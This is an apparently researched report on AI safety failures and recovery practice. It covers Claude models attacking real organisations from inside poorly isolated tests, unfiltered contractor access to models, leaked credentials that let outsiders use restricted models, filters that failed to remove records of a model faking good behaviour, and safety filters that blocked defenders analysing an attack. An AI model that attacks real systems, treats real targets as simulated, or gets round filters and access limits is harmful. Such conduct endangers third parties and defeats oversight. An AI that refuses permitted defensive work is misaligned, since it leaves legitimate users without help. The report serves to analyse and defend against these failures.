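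The July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude attacked a real organisation, four of them against the same one. Anthropic says only that Claude could have obtained internet access in the 141,006 runs, though thezvi treats them all as having open access. Attacks occurred in about one run in 23,500, so someone watching 1,000 random runs would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing one, whereas trying to open a web page from one of the misconfigured machines would have revealed the fault at once.

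Anthropic's security programme missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, even though it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers in the spring. The company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. The danger lay in what the model could do to other people's systems from inside a test, even if a test full of fictional companies looks harmless because it contains nothing worth stealing.

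The line telling the model it had no internet access was misleading because, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, it reflected what someone had intended and not the actual state of the machine.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September because he found the company's first answers insufficient. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also wrote that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is hard to dispute, because the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

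One of the models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same test, it continued the attack most of the time, so this behavior, though welcome, should not be treated as an access control.

### A filter that never ran

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 disclosed a gap in their coverage. Until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors assess the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of suspicious requests, so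 nothing alerted reviewers.

Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic writes that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had sent to the models in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests of the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have served either good or bad purposes.

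The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But thezvi, discussing biological risk more generally, points out that someone might lack only one or a few pieces of knowledge, and a short exchange could supply them. The review's reliability also depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude failed to flag. Staff could estimate this by reading a random sample of the conversations Claude judged harmless, but The Next Web doesn't mention one.

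Anthropic concluded that other such gaps are more likely to exist than it had thought. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the classifiers were still off, had rated the risk as very low and had not considered the contractors' platforms. The company now says the rating should have been low rather than very low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this correction in the category of known chemical and biological weapons. The August report also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

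The contractors' platforms had another weakness. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic, and the company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then in limited release, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

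In the same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The two accounts may describe the same event. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. If Bloomberg's source was right, the limit on users failed on its first day, even though Anthropic's list of approved organisations may have been correct.

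Anthropic usually acted within hours or days of learning about these problems. But it learned about the open connection from a competitor's disclosure, the stolen access from a tip, and the unmonitored agents from the damage they did.

### Filters that stop defenders

A control can also work as designed and still do harm. After the July attack, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models' safety filters blocked the analysis of attack code and commands. The team instead ran an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face complained that usage rules had obstructed its investigation, while the attacker had followed no such rules.

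The filters had little information to distinguish attackers from defenders, because an attacker who wants to improve a piece of malicious code and a defender who wants to understand it may submit the same text. A filter that examines only the text must allow both or block both. To tell them apart, the developer has to verify who is asking, which takes time. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access without the restrictive filters, through what it calls a trusted access programme, but only after the attack.

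Hugging Face was unusually well placed to find a substitute, because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital or a water company might not have a suitable model or anyone who could run it. Hugging Face's business also gives it a commercial reason to praise open models, but its complaint about the filters would be fair even without that motive.

A deployer can prepare by applying for trusted access before an attack and naming the staff who will use it. It can also keep an open-weight model that those staff have already tried. For the developer, trusted access is a risk because it exempts users from a filter, and the contractors had the same kind of exemption by mistake. If thousands of defenders have it, some of their passwords will eventually reach the wrong people. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting each exemption to named users and by continuing to record suspicious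 requests when it stops blocking them. On the contractors' platforms, the blocking and the recording were both off, so Anthropic had to search 133 million exchanges afterwards.

### The engineering critics

Some specialists think these failures call for better engineering more than better governance, and they dislike descriptions of AI systems escaping. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" in comments on the OpenAI incident quoted by Common Dreams. She said the word leads people to confuse autonomy with faulty rewards, on a task the AI was "directed and given access to do". She added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) or the tools engineers give these systems.

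Her point about access fits Anthropic's incidents even better than the OpenAI incident she was discussing. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown weakness, whereas Claude had an open connection. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain, because the same partner was involved in all four. On this reading, one correct network setting would have done more to prevent the incidents than a committee with a well-written trigger.

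Isolation has limits, though, because some tests and most useful agents need the internet. Anthropic notes that in August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In July Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had shown recklessness and a bias towards treating real systems as simulated. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, but it would not have corrected either tendency.

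The case for governance is that a configuration should have an owner, a reviewer and a process for exemptions. Two companies misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither checked it. A setting intended for one group removed the filters from another, on platforms that the company had left out of its risk assessment. A technician could probably have corrected either fault quickly, but someone first had to assign a technician to check. Anthropic has since asked its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which assigns responsibility as well as adding a technical check.

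Having a reviewer check the owner's configuration works well for faults that the reviewer could see. It is much less effective against an unknown flaw in the isolation software, because both people can approve the configuration in good faith. Reviewers also make mistakes. When automated monitors at Anthropic flagged flawed training environments, people dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

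Another case suggests that naming an owner may not be enough, even for a visible fault. Anthropic had filters meant to keep records of a model faking good behaviour out of its training data. thezvi quotes the company's admission that the filters had failed unnoticed for several generations of models, partly because its teams had misunderstood each other about what the filters should do. A named owner might not have discovered this, but would probably have done so if required to show every month that the filters were removing something.

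The engineers are right about where the repair has to be made, and their argument is strongest when a simple technical barrier would remove the need for human judgement. But governance determines whether anyone tests that barrier once it is in place.

### What a company can verify beforehand

The most direct way to test a filter is to send a harmless request that it should block. Staff can do this every day through each route to the model and raise an alarm if the model answers. The contractors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a daily test would have limited the unfiltered traffic to roughly that amount, less than a third of 1 per cent of the actual total. But this would have worked only if the test had covered the contractors' platforms, which in February the company did not yet consider a source of risk.

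Comparing the number of requests a model answers with the number its classifier examines, as bookkeepers compare two sets of records, can help staff detect forgotten routes around the classifier. Suppose the model answers 10 million requests in a day and the classifier examines 9.6 million. Staff can tell that 400,000 requests went unchecked, even if they don't know where those requests came from. If approved exemptions account for 150,000, the other 250,000 come from either a fault or an unrecorded exemption. The two counts must come from separate systems, because a setting that removed requests from both would leave no difference between them.

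Testing settles some things in advance and leaves others open:

| Control | What staff can verify beforehand | What may become clear only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Whether an ordinary account can open the restricted version | Whether approved users share or lose their credentials |
| Limits on connections | Whether a machine inside the environment can reach the internet | Whether the isolation software has an unknown flaw |
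| Filters | Whether they run on every known route and block known examples | Whether they miss new kinds of request or obstruct defenders |
| Exemptions | Whether each has an owner, an approver and an end date | Whether reviewers approve requests without examining them |

Outsiders who try to defeat a control can expose some of its hidden gaps early. Anthropic let a METR staff member test its internal monitoring, and the tester found several new weaknesses. According to thezvi, the company said none was as severe as those it already knew about. That offers limited reassurance, because it means the monitoring already had worse weaknesses that the company knew about.

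For the gaps that remain, discovery time matters more than repair time. Anthropic took several weeks to learn of the contractors' access and 90 minutes to contain it, so halving the containment time would have made almost no difference. Records that someone reviewed, kept by a system the exempted users could not switch off, would have helped much more.

Security teams can test for obstructive filters before an attack by giving the logs of an old incident to the models they plan to rely on and seeing how much of the analysis the filters allow. After an afternoon's trial, they would know whether to apply for trusted access or set up a model of their own.

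## Do recovery tests predict a real recovery?

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, believed it had several ways to recover its main database. At about 23.30 UTC, an engineer trying to repair the standby copy deleted files from the live database by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the staff's search for another copy.

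The standby was unusable because an engineer had emptied it earlier that evening as part of the repair. The storage for the daily backups was also empty, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time it ran. The program sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because the staff assumed that their other methods were enough.

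GitLab recovered from a copy of its database that an engineer happened to have made for an unrelated test about six hours before the accident. The copy was on slow disks, so moving it took around 18 hours. The company lost every database change made between the copy and the accident, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Without that copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody had been responsible for doing so.

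Someone who read GitLab's procedures might have found nothing wrong with them. Managers who talked through the loss of a database would probably have said, and believed, that they would restore the latest daily backup. An engineer who tried to restore it would have found within minutes that the backup storage was empty.

### From reading the plan to switching off the system

Recovery tests differ mainly in how much of the real work people carry out. Staff at the invented hospital from earlier sections could begin by reading the plan for working without the triage assistant, and might find that the manager who authorises the switch to paper has left. In a tabletop exercise, they might discover that the duty doctor and the head nurse each expect the other to decide when to switch. A drill on a quiet afternoon would show how long the nurses take to find the paper forms and start using them.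 The hospital could also switch the assistant off on a busy evening, with an extra nurse on duty to keep patients safe.

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Compare the plan with current staff, contracts and systems | Missing roles, old phone numbers, contradictory steps | Whether any step works |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an invented incident | Disputes over authority, information that nobody would have | Whether the equipment works, and how long each step takes |
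| Functional drill | Carry out part of the plan, such as restoring a backup | Broken backups, missing permissions, realistic times | What happens under full load or when key people are absent |
| Deliberate failure of a live system | Switch off something that customers are using | Hidden dependencies, alerts that reach nobody | Failures that staff did not imagine or would not dare to cause |

The best-known example of deliberate failure is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to repair whatever breaks. This is a much better test than a drill announced in advance, because nobody can prepare for it. But it is safe only for an organisation that already copes well with small failures, because a company in GitLab's position would have lost data before finding out that its backups did not work.

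People also behave differently in a test. They know when it will end, they have no angry customers on the phone, and a wrong decision does no harm. A tabletop exercise is therefore decent evidence about whether people know their roles, but weak evidence about whether they would use their authority to stop a model when doing so costs money.

### What governments and developers have rehearsed

The public record consists mostly of tabletop exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first one on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. MeriTalk reported that the exercise lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and technology companies. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims were to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage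 AI incident, what they could tell one another and the government, and where their plans needed improvement.

CISA used a second exercise to test a draft of its playbook for such incidents, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators as the players. That is a good use of a tabletop exercise, because a confusing instruction is easy to correct in a draft. But CISA's aims were cooperation and information sharing, and neither exercise required anyone to restore a system. The 2024 exercise also took place two years before groups of agents attacked a real company, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

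*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that provide more evidence about decisions. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

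The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. They could not assess the model's dangers independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help. The participants concluded that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

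These findings about what governments lack are fairly convincing because similar problems came up in three countries. The proposed remedies are less certain to work. Every group played without an agreed threshold, so nobody knows whether a group with one would have acted sooner or argued about whether the situation had reached it. Running the same scenario with two groups, only one of which had a threshold, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

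Outsiders know very little about developers' recovery exercises. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, electricity or water. The scenarios include agents escaping from an internal test. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said the company does not regard those scenarios as inevitable.

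According to the Axios text, which Ya Libnan reprinted, Anthropic declined to comment, and the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, which prepares for the political consequences. A deployer can't learn from the article whether OpenAI or Anthropic has ever rehearsed withdrawing a model, how often, or how long it took. A developer could publish how long its recovery drills took without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

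### When an AI service is really back

GitLab's engineers could check whether projects and comments were back in the database. An AI service is harder to check, because it can answer every request promptly and still give bad answers.

Besides its model, the hospital's triage assistant has a prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions. It also relies on the hospital's own rules, a tool that writes to the patient record, credentials for that tool, and monitoring that alerts staff when something goes wrong. If engineers restore an older model but keep the newer prompt, the assistant may misread the urgency scale. If the credentials have expired, it may produce sound assessments that never reach a nurse. Staff won't notice either fault quickly if the monitoring is still set up for the model that failed.

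A deployer can restore only the parts it controls. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, which draws on interviews with the industry analysts Johnny Yu and Todd Thiemann, distinguishes restoring those parts from replacing a model that another company runs. Yu says a deployer can keep copies of its prompts and outputs but, as far as he knows, cannot move login details or unfinished conversations to another provider's model. He also thinks AI mostly speeds up existing applications and is seldom their core, so deployers should restore the application first. This is true of many offices, but much less so of a service that an agent runs from end to end.

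Thiemann warns that the most recent backup may be the wrong one to use after an attack. If someone has planted false data in the documents a model retrieves, the latest backup contains that data too. Staff may have to restore an older backup and lose more work than their recovery point objective allows.

Agents make recovery harder because someone must also undo what they did. Suppose an agent changes 4,000 customer records in an hour and gets 150 of them wrong. Restoring the records from before that hour would correct the 150 errors but also erase 3,850 legitimate changes. Staff can do better only if they have a log of each change and a way to tell which ones were wrong. To test this in a drill, the organization can plant a known number of false changes in a copy of the records, then count how many the staff find and how many correct changes they reverse by mistake.

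On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

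The rollback took about a day, even though the earlier model was available and the developer wanted to use it. A trial on a few machines would probably have taken much less time, because the delay came from making the change safely across a very large service. The quick change to the instructions was at least as valuable as the rollback, and a rehearsal could include it as a separate step with its own time limit.

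OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests had not caught the fault. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly wrong, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. If staff had relied on the same tests to approve a repaired version, that version could have been sycophantic too. OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the test results look good.

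Microsoft's records suggest that people often find such faults before monitoring does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers or engineers reported 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, against 13.7 per cent of the others. False alarms were also more common for the AI services, at 11.0 against 3.8 per cent. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the monitoring tools had also been adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

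A deployer can check the assistant's behaviour itself as part of recovery. The hospital could keep 300 past cases on which senior doctors have agreed, run them through any restored or substitute assistant, and let a named doctor decide whether the errors are acceptable. In the invented misuse case, the assistant returned on the previous model five minutes within the hospital's 45-minute objective, but nobody at the hospital had checked whether it still sorted patients correctly. A ten-minute check would have made the hospital miss that objective. Its drills should measure recovery time up to the doctor's approval, because an assistant that is answering again may still be unsafe to use.

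### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday 12 June 2026 tested whether deployers could find a substitute with no warning. It followed an order from the US Commerce Department, which used export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. If that period began when the order arrived, it ended at 6.51 p.m. In India, where many companies build software on American models, the order arrived at 2.51 a.m. on Saturday.

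Executives of Indian technology companies told NDTV that the shutdown was a shock. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz said that companies could lose whole business processes redesigned around AI, and Ashish Tandon of Indusface said that a foreign government's decision had caused their outage. The executives recommended using several providers, seeking protection in contracts and building software that can switch between models. The advice is sensible, but none of them estimated the losses.

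The losses may have been smaller than the interviews suggest, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an online training company, dates the model's release to 9 June. Anyone who used it in a product on 12 June had been using something else the week before, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. A company that had saved its earlier prompts and settings could in principle go back to them the same evening. A withdrawal after a year of dependence would be a much harder test, and the events of June are little evidence of how deployers would cope with one.

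Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, pointed to software that adopts the latest model automatically. It advised companies to search for every name their systems might use for the model, including in test systems and fallback settings. A fallback that points to a withdrawn model will fail when someone needs it, as GitLab's empty storage did.

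Greenberg Traurig also warned that another model might not be a lawful or acceptable replacement. Promises to customers, restrictions on where data may go, or the rules of a regulated industry could require a review first. If only engineers ran a functional drill, they would miss this problem because the substitute would still answer every request. The review is much easier to finish in advance than during a failure.

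During an ordinary outage, software that cannot reach a model directly should automatically try the same model through another cloud provider. Under the June order, this might have broken the law. Greenberg Traurig told companies to confirm that no supplier was still sending their requests to the withdrawn models by another route. A deployer therefore needs two drills, one in which the route to a model fails and one in which using the model is prohibited.

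Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned to general use on 1 July, because Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and send them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back slightly later, and that within days some users complained of refused biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding work would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at distinguishing misuse. A deployer that had waited nineteen days and reconnected its software therefore needed the same check of behaviour as a company that had switched to another model.

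### Three providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had overlapping outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* lists the times and the companies' statements.

| Provider | Times (Pacific) | What the company disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.23 to 9.16 | Errors on Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | The cause |
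| OpenAI | About 7.43 to 9.15 | A routing error | What led to the error |
| xAI | Reported by 7.45, over at 10.05 | An outage at SpaceX's data centre in Memphis | What failed there |

SpaceX, which runs both Grok and the Memphis site, confirmed that the Memphis failure caused Grok's outage. The failure is also a plausible cause of Anthropic's outage, because Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, and SpaceX apologised to its "compute partners" for the disruption. But SpaceX didn't name those partners, and Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others.

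The link to OpenAI is speculation. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, which fits that explanation but also fits others, including an unrelated mistake by an engineer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, said its services were working normally.

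Claude and ChatGPT were both failing for 92 minutes, and this was the period that mattered for a deployer with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its fallback. The hypothetical hospital would have missed its 45-minute objective even with two providers, and would have had to work on paper.

How often this should happen depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that each of two providers is down for 0.5 per cent of the year, or 43.8 hours. If the failures are independent, the expected time with both down is

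0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that a tenth of one provider's downtime coincides with the other's. The expected time with both down becomes

0.1 × 43.8 hours ≈ 4.4 hours a year

which is 20 times as long. A second provider is still worth having, as it covers about nine-tenths of the downtime. But a deployer that has promised its customers an interruption of no more than 13 minutes a year would break the promise badly.

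The average of 13 minutes a year is also misleading, because overlaps don't happen every year and last longer when they do. If outages last two hours, each provider has about 22 a year. Two independent providers would then both be down about once every four and a half years, for an hour on average. Three providers make three pairs, so some pair would overlap by chance about every eighteen months. The September overlap between OpenAI and the others is therefore weak evidence that their failures are connected.

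Deployers can't wait for enough overlapping outages to measure how closely providers' failures are linked, so they have to find out what the providers share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that when providers don't explain overlapping failures, customers can't judge how much risk those providers have in common. He wants customers to map their dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath each provider. A customer who had done this in the summer would have known that Claude and Grok might both depend on SpaceX, and would have been less likely to choose one as the fallback for the other.

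A drill can't easily reproduce the domino effect, whether or not it happened in September. One company moving its requests to a second provider on a quiet afternoon adds little load, but during a large outage thousands of companies may do the same within minutes. The drill shows that the deployer's software can switch providers. Only a contract for reserved capacity gives the deployer much reason to expect that the second provider will have room for its requests.

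### How much a successful drill proves

Suppose that a deployer rehearses its switch to a second provider every month, and it works every time for a year. If the switch has a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

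Passing all twelve drills in a year therefore does not rule out a failure rate above one in five. A switch that fails one time in ten would pass all twelve 28 per cent of the time.

This uncertainty matters as much as the connection between providers. In the example with overlapping failures, the second provider is available for 39.4 of the 43.8 hours when the first is down. If 22 per cent of switches fail, and each failure lasts for the whole outage, the deployer loses another 8.7 hours a year, about twice the 4.4 hours it loses because both providers are down.

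More drills reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. The deployer needs 59 successful drills in a row to lower the upper limit to 5 per cent, which would take almost five years of monthly drills, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a restored assistant that gets all 300 of the hospital's stored cases right could still have a true error rate of 1 per cent on similar patients.

Software can run drills much more often than people can. *BCP for AI*, a blog post about an open-source financial assistant called Genie, describes a test that runs whenever a programmer proposes a change to the code. The test makes the AI adviser crash, then checks that a simple backup program without AI answers within the time limit, tells the customer that the information may be out of date, and records the failure. If any check fails, the change cannot go ahead. The backup program can show a customer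 yesterday's portfolio but should refuse to move money.

The post argues that this prevents a fallback from decaying unnoticed while programmers change the code around it, which is the best reason for such a test. It also claims that such fallbacks raised the availability customers experience from about 95 to 99.5 per cent, but attributes the figures only to unnamed "teams". Passing the automatic test 299 times would not prove a failure rate below 1 per cent, because the test causes the same crash in the same way each time, and the later passes add very little information about other kinds of crash.

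The calculation assumes that the drills are representative of real failures, but announced drills on weekday afternoons are not. Twelve varied drills would be better evidence than twelve identical ones, even though the formula gives the same answer for both. The deployer could hold one at night, another when the person with the password is on holiday, and another in which the main model still responds but gives bad answers. It should expect some of these to fail. If a company's drills always succeed, it may be choosing conditions that are too easy.

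### What usually breaks

Records of past outages can help testers choose the conditions for a recovery test. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models. About 60 per cent were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. About 40 per cent of these failures were timeouts, in which the answer did not arrive within the time limit. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty computers, accounted for about 20 per cent of all incidents.

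About 96 per cent of the incidents affected a single endpoint (an address to which software sends requests). Only about 28 per cent needed an urgent code fix. Engineers ended many of the others by rerouting requests, adding capacity or moving work between machines. Chen and colleagues likewise found that code faults caused 21.5 per cent of the serious incidents in their sample, but code changes made up only 7.6 per cent of the fixes, because engineers under time pressure prefer quick measures such as a rollback.

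This suggests that deployers should rehearse small failures most often. Typically, one model would slow down or stop answering while the provider's other models still worked. Software that waits for an answer will handle this worse than a clean shutdown, because a failed request looks like a slow one until the time limit passes. Ranganathan and colleagues also found that the servers often kept sending requests to engines that could not serve them, so deployers shouldn't rely on the provider to declare a failure promptly.

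The studies are a poor guide to the worst events. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the 156 incidents were all of grade 2 or an intermediate grade just below it. A government order or the failure of a whole data centre would not resemble the typical case. Both studies also cover only one company, and some of their authors worked there. Most importantly, neither study recorded whether the engineers had rehearsed the failure, so they cannot show how well a drill predicts recovery time. Chen and colleagues did find that AI incidents took about 70 per cent longer to mitigate than other cloud incidents, which is a reason not to apply recovery times from drills on older systems to AI systems.

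### What financial rules require

Banks face stricter testing requirements than most deployers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical functions. The tests must include switching from main systems to reserve ones. Firms must also periodically test restoring from backups, which is the test GitLab lacked. Regulators require some large firms to carry out simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years.

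A bank that buys access to a language model for a critical function would almost certainly have to treat it as an outside technology service under the Act, although the Act does not single out language models. The bank would then need a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Such a plan would have helped in June, provided it did not depend on a notice period. Exit plans normally assume an orderly transfer over weeks or months, but Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

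A yearly test may also be too rare for a service that changes often. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before the sycophancy episode. If a supplier changes a model that a bank relies on, the bank's last test may no longer apply, even if the bank has changed nothing. The bank can reduce this problem by asking for a fixed version of the model and treating each new version as a substantial change.

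In India, Recommendation 21 of FREE-AI, a report for the Reserve Bank on responsible AI in finance, covers continuity. *BCP for AI* summarises it as a duty to keep customer services running when AI systems fail. This is close to the duty to maintain a minimum service without AI, but the recommendation is not binding until the regulator turns it into a rule.

Supervisors can check that a bank held its yearly test much more easily than they can judge whether the test was realistic. They could ask for the time from failure to approved service, the conditions of each drill and the number of drills that failed. A bank that reports failing two of twelve varied drills and explains what it repaired afterwards may be better prepared than one that reports passing twelve drills held on quiet afternoons.

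## Is there evidence that prepared organisations suffer less harm?

No study seems to have compared the harm from frontier AI failures at prepared organisations with the harm at similar unprepared ones. Without that comparison, a supervisor who knows how a bank's drills went still can't tell whether its customers would lose less money in a real failure. The nearest substitutes are a study of public reports of AI incidents and several scorecards that grade what companies and governments have published. The evidence from surgery and computer security is better, but mixed.

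### Signs of preparation in 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to answer this question. The study used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures compiled mostly from news reports, to see whether companies had the monitoring, reporting and response arrangements called for by the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

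The database held 1,365 records. The researchers kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026, then used a keyword search and manual review to select the 1,123 that were relevant to governance after release. They excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568. Two more rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other poor fits, leaving 480.

A program searched the reports and database entries for evidence on nine provisions. For example, it counted words about remediation or correction as evidence of a response to risk, and words about recall, suspension or shutdown as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. For each provision that applied, an incident could be rated compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or as having too little evidence to judge.

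The study, which appeared in May 2026, reports very large gaps:

| Arrangement before the incident | Incidents with no sign of it |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the effect on data protection | 99.6% |
| Incident response plan | 92.7% |
| Accountability structure | 91.5% |
| Continuous monitoring | 90.6% |
| Communication protocol | 90.6% |

Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the study through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The study's researchers judged 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5 per cent) at least partially compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, against 24 of the other 456 (5.3 per cent).

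Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can make only one improvement should start with internal monitoring. They use the 24 incidents as a rough picture of good governance and suggest that compliance with the EU duty could rise from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

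### Problems with the coding

Their warning is too weak, because the coding itself produces part of the gap. The researchers judged compliance with the monitoring duty by combining monitoring keywords with the method of detection. Detection by the company therefore counted as evidence of monitoring, while detection by a journalist did not.

Three of the 24 internally detected incidents still fell short. A statistical test found a less than one in 1,000 chance that a gap this large would arise by chance alone, but it cannot rule out that the way incidents were coded affected the result. The gap was much smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent, under the NIST framework, which also let companies earn credit by withdrawing their systems.

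Silence in a news report is also poor evidence that a plan was missing. A journalist writing about a chatbot's harmful advice has little reason to ask who was on call that night. The share of incidents that show a plan depends on two things:

share of companies with a plan × chance that the reports mention it = share of incidents showing a plan

In the study, 7.3 per cent of companies had reports that mentioned a plan. If reports mentioned every plan that existed, that would also be the share of companies with one, but if they mentioned only one plan in ten, the share would be 73 per cent. The finding is therefore consistent with plans being either rare or common.

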